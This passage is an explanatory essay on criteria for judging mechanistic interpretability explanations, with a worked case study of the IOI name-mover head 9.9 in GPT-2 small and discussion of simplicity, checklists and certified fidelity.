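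Answering the last question can lead a researcher to revisit the first. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, a claim about particular heads would be too specific, and the researcher should describe the mechanism at a higher level.

A study doesn't have to answer every question, but its conclusion shouldn't go beyond the ones it has answered. Hu and colleagues illustrate the questions with published work but don't use them to audit any explanation from start to finish.

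### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, proposes a framework for choosing between competing explanations. A valid explanation must concern the network itself (not, for instance, the procedure that picks words from its output), refer to real entities inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make testable predictions. Researchers then compare valid explanations by their virtues, which include simplicity, consistency, the use of general laws, and those in the next table. In the table, E is the explanation, and "old data" means the data available when researchers built it.

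| Virtue | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(old data, given E) | It fits what researchers already knew |
| Fruitfulness | P(new data, given E) | It fits what they found out later |
| Precision | expected log-probability of the data if E is true | It rules out many possible results |
| Co-explanation | log of P(all old data, given E) ÷ product of P(each observation, given E) | It accounts for observations together better than one at a time |
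| Hard to vary | E is at a local maximum of log P(old data, given E) − k(E), where k is complexity | No small edit improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity |

Suppose an explanation implies that two tasks rely on the same attention head and that a certain intervention has a 50% chance of disabling it. The probability of damage to each task is then 0.5. The probability of damage to both is also 0.5, compared with 0.25 if the tasks relied on separate mechanisms. If the intervention damages both tasks, the co-explanation is log(0.5 / 0.25), or log 2.

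The definition of "hard to vary" doesn't quite capture the idea behind it, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch. He contrasts explaining winter by the tilt of the Earth's axis with a Greek myth in which winter comes because a goddess misses her daughter. The myth makes predictions, but anyone could replace its characters without changing those predictions. Under the formula, replacing one goddess with another changes neither the fit nor the complexity, so the myth can tie with all its variants for the maximum and still count as hard to vary. If ties counted as failures, almost any explanation would fail, because someone could replace one of its words with an equally long synonym.

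Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated four methods against these virtues. Sorting a network's activations into clusters gives testable predictions but no chain of causes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be too easy to adjust, since some features hardly affect the output and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuit analysis does well on accuracy and testability but badly on unification, because researchers usually explain each task separately even when two circuits share components. Compact proofs got the best ratings, mainly because the method measures accuracy and simplicity directly. The ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements of methods, so they don't show whether any particular circuit or proof is based on a correct explanation.

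### Three criteria for families of methods

Lee and colleagues use a shorter list. A claim must be falsifiable, it must be reproducible across repeated runs and new kinds of input, and it must predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. They regard the first two as necessary but not sufficient, and applied all three to four families of methods:

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
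|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention weights as explanations | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have labelled, such as the signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, then bases its answer on them. Experts can correct a predicted concept and see whether the answer improves, which makes claims about the concept easy to test. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail on reproducibility partly because the meaning of their features can depend on the data. In one case, a feature linked to refusal in chat-formatted text didn't generalize to ordinary web text.

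In Lee and colleagues' ratings, none of the four families met all three criteria. Only probing got a clear "yes" for reproducibility, although probes can also succeed reliably on untrained networks. Lee and colleagues give no scoring procedure, and they don't rate circuit analysis, which produced most of the explanations discussed here.

| Proposal | What it requires | What would fail | Use by its authors |
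|---|---|---|---|
| Vilas and colleagues | A description of the task, algorithm and operations, matched to components | A location without an operation | Discussion of published studies |
| *Evaluating Explanations* | Four validity conditions, then as many virtues as possible | A correlation with no chain of causes | Ratings of four methods |
| Hu and colleagues | Separate evidence for use, role and organization | A claimed role supported only by a causal effect | Illustrations from published studies |
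| Lee and colleagues | Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims | A feature whose meaning changes with the data | Ratings of four families of methods |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a framework with five dimensions of evaluation and a protocol that combines them.

### Does one attention head copy the correct name?

The requirements are easier to judge on a single claim. Wang and colleagues concluded that certain attention heads in GPT-2 small, which they called "name movers", copy the correct name to the output in indirect object identification (IOI). One of them is head 9.9, the head numbered 9 in layer 9. The claim about this head needs separate evidence that the head matters, that it copies names, and that the name it copies is the correct one.

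Researchers can test whether the head matters by measuring its direct contribution to the model's ratings of the two names, and by removing it. Removal alone is a poor guide here because backup heads take over. A researcher should hold the backup heads at their usual values and repeat the experiment with more than one kind of replacement value, since the circuit's scores depend on that choice. *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that reviews the evidence on the IOI circuit, reports that researchers have measured the name movers' direct contributions to the output. Together with the backup effect, these measurements are good evidence that the name movers are causally relevant on the sentences tested.

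None of this evidence establishes that the head copies. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head could raise the model's score for "Mary" as the next word in several ways. Two further interventions would distinguish between them. One would force the head to attend to "John", and the other would leave its attention on "Mary" but replace the information it reads there with the information for "Anna".

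| What the head might do | Result of forcing attention to "John" | Result of substituting "Anna" |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the name it attends to | "John" rises | "Anna" rises |
| Pass on the position it attends to, so that later layers can look up the name | "John" rises | "Mary" rises |
| Supply the right name wherever it attends | "Mary" rises | "Mary" rises |

The weights provide a different kind of evidence. If the head copies names, then multiplying the representation of "Mary" by the matrices that determine the head's output should give a result that favours "Mary". *Case Study* reports that the weights of head 9.9 and two other name movers have this kind of copying structure. This makes copying quite plausible, and more so than further removals would, because it doesn't depend on how the rest of the network reacts to an intervention. The researcher should also test words that aren't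 names, because a head that copies any word it attends to has a broader role than the label "name mover" suggests.

In the claim that head 9.9 copies the correct name, the word "correct" is the least secure part. If the head copies whatever name it attends to, then earlier heads determine which name that is, by steering its attention away from the repeated one. Calling the name "correct" therefore makes the claim depend on how the circuit is organized, as well as on the role of head 9.9.

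For the whole algorithm, several things are still missing:

- The published explanation leaves some steps undefined, such as exactly what information the earlier heads pass on. A researcher can apply the axioms of Palumbo and colleagues only to an explanation that defines every step.
- It doesn't explain how the model chooses when both names occur twice, although the model often chooses correctly.
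- Repeated searches have found other circuits that perform the task, with only a small core in common. Tests of the published circuit by itself don't rule these out.
- The algorithm may not hold for other families of models, as Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia suggests.

The evidence is good that the head is relevant, fairly good that it copies on the kind of sentence tested, and incomplete for the three-step algorithm. Vilas and colleagues name the IOI study as a good example of breaking a circuit into entities that perform activities. That description is fair, and others could find where the algorithm goes wrong partly because Wang and colleagues were so specific.

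### Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory virtues as reliable signs of truth, so in their view the simpler of two equally accurate explanations is more likely to be true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, by contrast, argued in 1980 that simplicity can be a reason to use a theory but not to believe it.

In Bayesian terms, simplicity affects an explanation's prior probability. One common rule halves that probability for every extra bit needed to describe the explanation. If algorithm A for XOR takes two bits fewer than algorithm B, the rule makes A four times as likely as B before the experiment, whatever the network's weights are. The rule is a good guide only if training tends to produce algorithms that are short in the language used to describe them. Researchers could check this on networks with known mechanisms, but most of those mechanisms began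 as short programs, so the sample would be biased towards simplicity.

Which explanation is simpler also depends on how simplicity is measured. An SAE usually counts as simpler if fewer of its features are active. By that measure, a dictionary with a single feature for "blue square" beats one with separate features for "blue" and "square". That advantage disappears if simplicity means description length. With three colours and three shapes, it takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, to specify one of the nine combinations directly or to specify the colour and shape separately. *Evaluating Explanations* reports that measuring SAEs by description length reduced undesirable feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size. These results are a good reason to prefer description length, but they are better evidence that simplicity is useful than that simpler explanations are more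 likely to be true.

Unification has a similar weakness. *Evaluating Explanations* cites Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, who point out that conspiracy theories connect many unrelated facts and explain details that the official version does not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that most of these theories are bad explanations because they are too complicated, but this reply works only if simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

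Fruitfulness has a clearer link to truth, because we have no special reason to expect a false explanation to fit data collected after someone built it. This link can still fail. One map falsely connected the topic of a sentence to its sentiment, yet it kept working on new words.

### Trading one criterion for another

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat their four validity conditions as compulsory but let researchers weigh the virtues according to their purpose. An example in their paper shows why some conditions need to be compulsory, or at least weighted more than others. A complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input is a valid explanation by their definition. In their ratings, it satisfies seven of the fourteen criteria, including accuracy, precision and consistency, and fails the other seven, including simplicity and fruitfulness. If every criterion counted equally, it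 would get half marks, although it tells a researcher almost nothing new.

A researcher can reasonably give up some accuracy for simplicity if she reports how much accuracy she gave up. An algorithm that matches the network on 95% of inputs may be far more useful than an exact one that is too complex to follow.

Letting one kind of evidence make up for another is much less reasonable, because they support different claims. Removing head 9.9 under a hundred more conditions would strengthen the case that the head matters, but would do little to show that it copies names. A researcher who can't test whether it copies names can still publish the weaker claim that it affects the choice between names. In this respect, Hu and colleagues' separate questions are more useful than an overall score, because the answers show which claim the researcher can make.

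### Whether checklists reward demanding tests

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) provides a checklist for claims that a circuit is minimal. An auditing tool checks whether an explanation gives clear evidence on each item, including necessity, sufficiency, tests on held-out data, causal interventions, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds. In a demonstration, a toy explanation of an IOI circuit passed most of the items but failed two because it didn't cover multiple initializations or explore ties during the search.

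Ties can change the result of a search that repeatedly deletes the least important connection. If two connections do the same job, deleting either one makes the other necessary, so the search can end with different circuits depending on which it deletes first. A researcher can therefore use the failed item to see where to look for a rival circuit.

A pass on the checklist is harder to interpret. A circuit can satisfy the item on null baselines by outperforming small random circuits, which almost any reasonable circuit does, or by outperforming circuits designed to be nearly right. Either result satisfies the item, but probably only the second test would have rejected a slightly wrong circuit. By its own description, the checklist isn't exhaustive and is meant to help identify common fallacies. Hu and colleagues say their principles are better applied repeatedly, as results come in, than used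 as a "static checklist".

Assessors may also disagree about what counts as a pass. In their audit of stated assumptions, Lin and Liu recorded "no" for whether the IOI paper by Wang and colleagues had a test that could show its claim to be false. Yet one of Wang and colleagues' predictions failed, so at least part of their explanation was testable. Lin and Liu may have meant a stricter kind of test, but a reader who saw only the "no" would be misled about the paper.

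A standard is harder to satisfy superficially if it specifies the order of the work. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes three stages. The researcher first derives a prediction from the mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and tests it blind on models she hasn't used. She then intervenes at different strengths, with controls, and reports the size of the effects and any possible confounders. Finally, she tests whether the claim holds on new kinds of input. Registering the prediction prevents her from choosing it after seeing the result, but rival explanations may still predict the same result.

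*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a way to sample inputs and interventions, score each result, and put limits on the average score that remain valid even if the researcher keeps checking and stops whenever she likes. A high score still doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct, because the score depends on which interventions she samples. For example, a researcher who sampled only the six transplants that fit the false explanation of the XOR network could certify a score close to 100% for it, whereas sampling evenly from all twelve would bring the score down to about 50%. In the paper's tests on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, the results also depended on which interventions were sampled.
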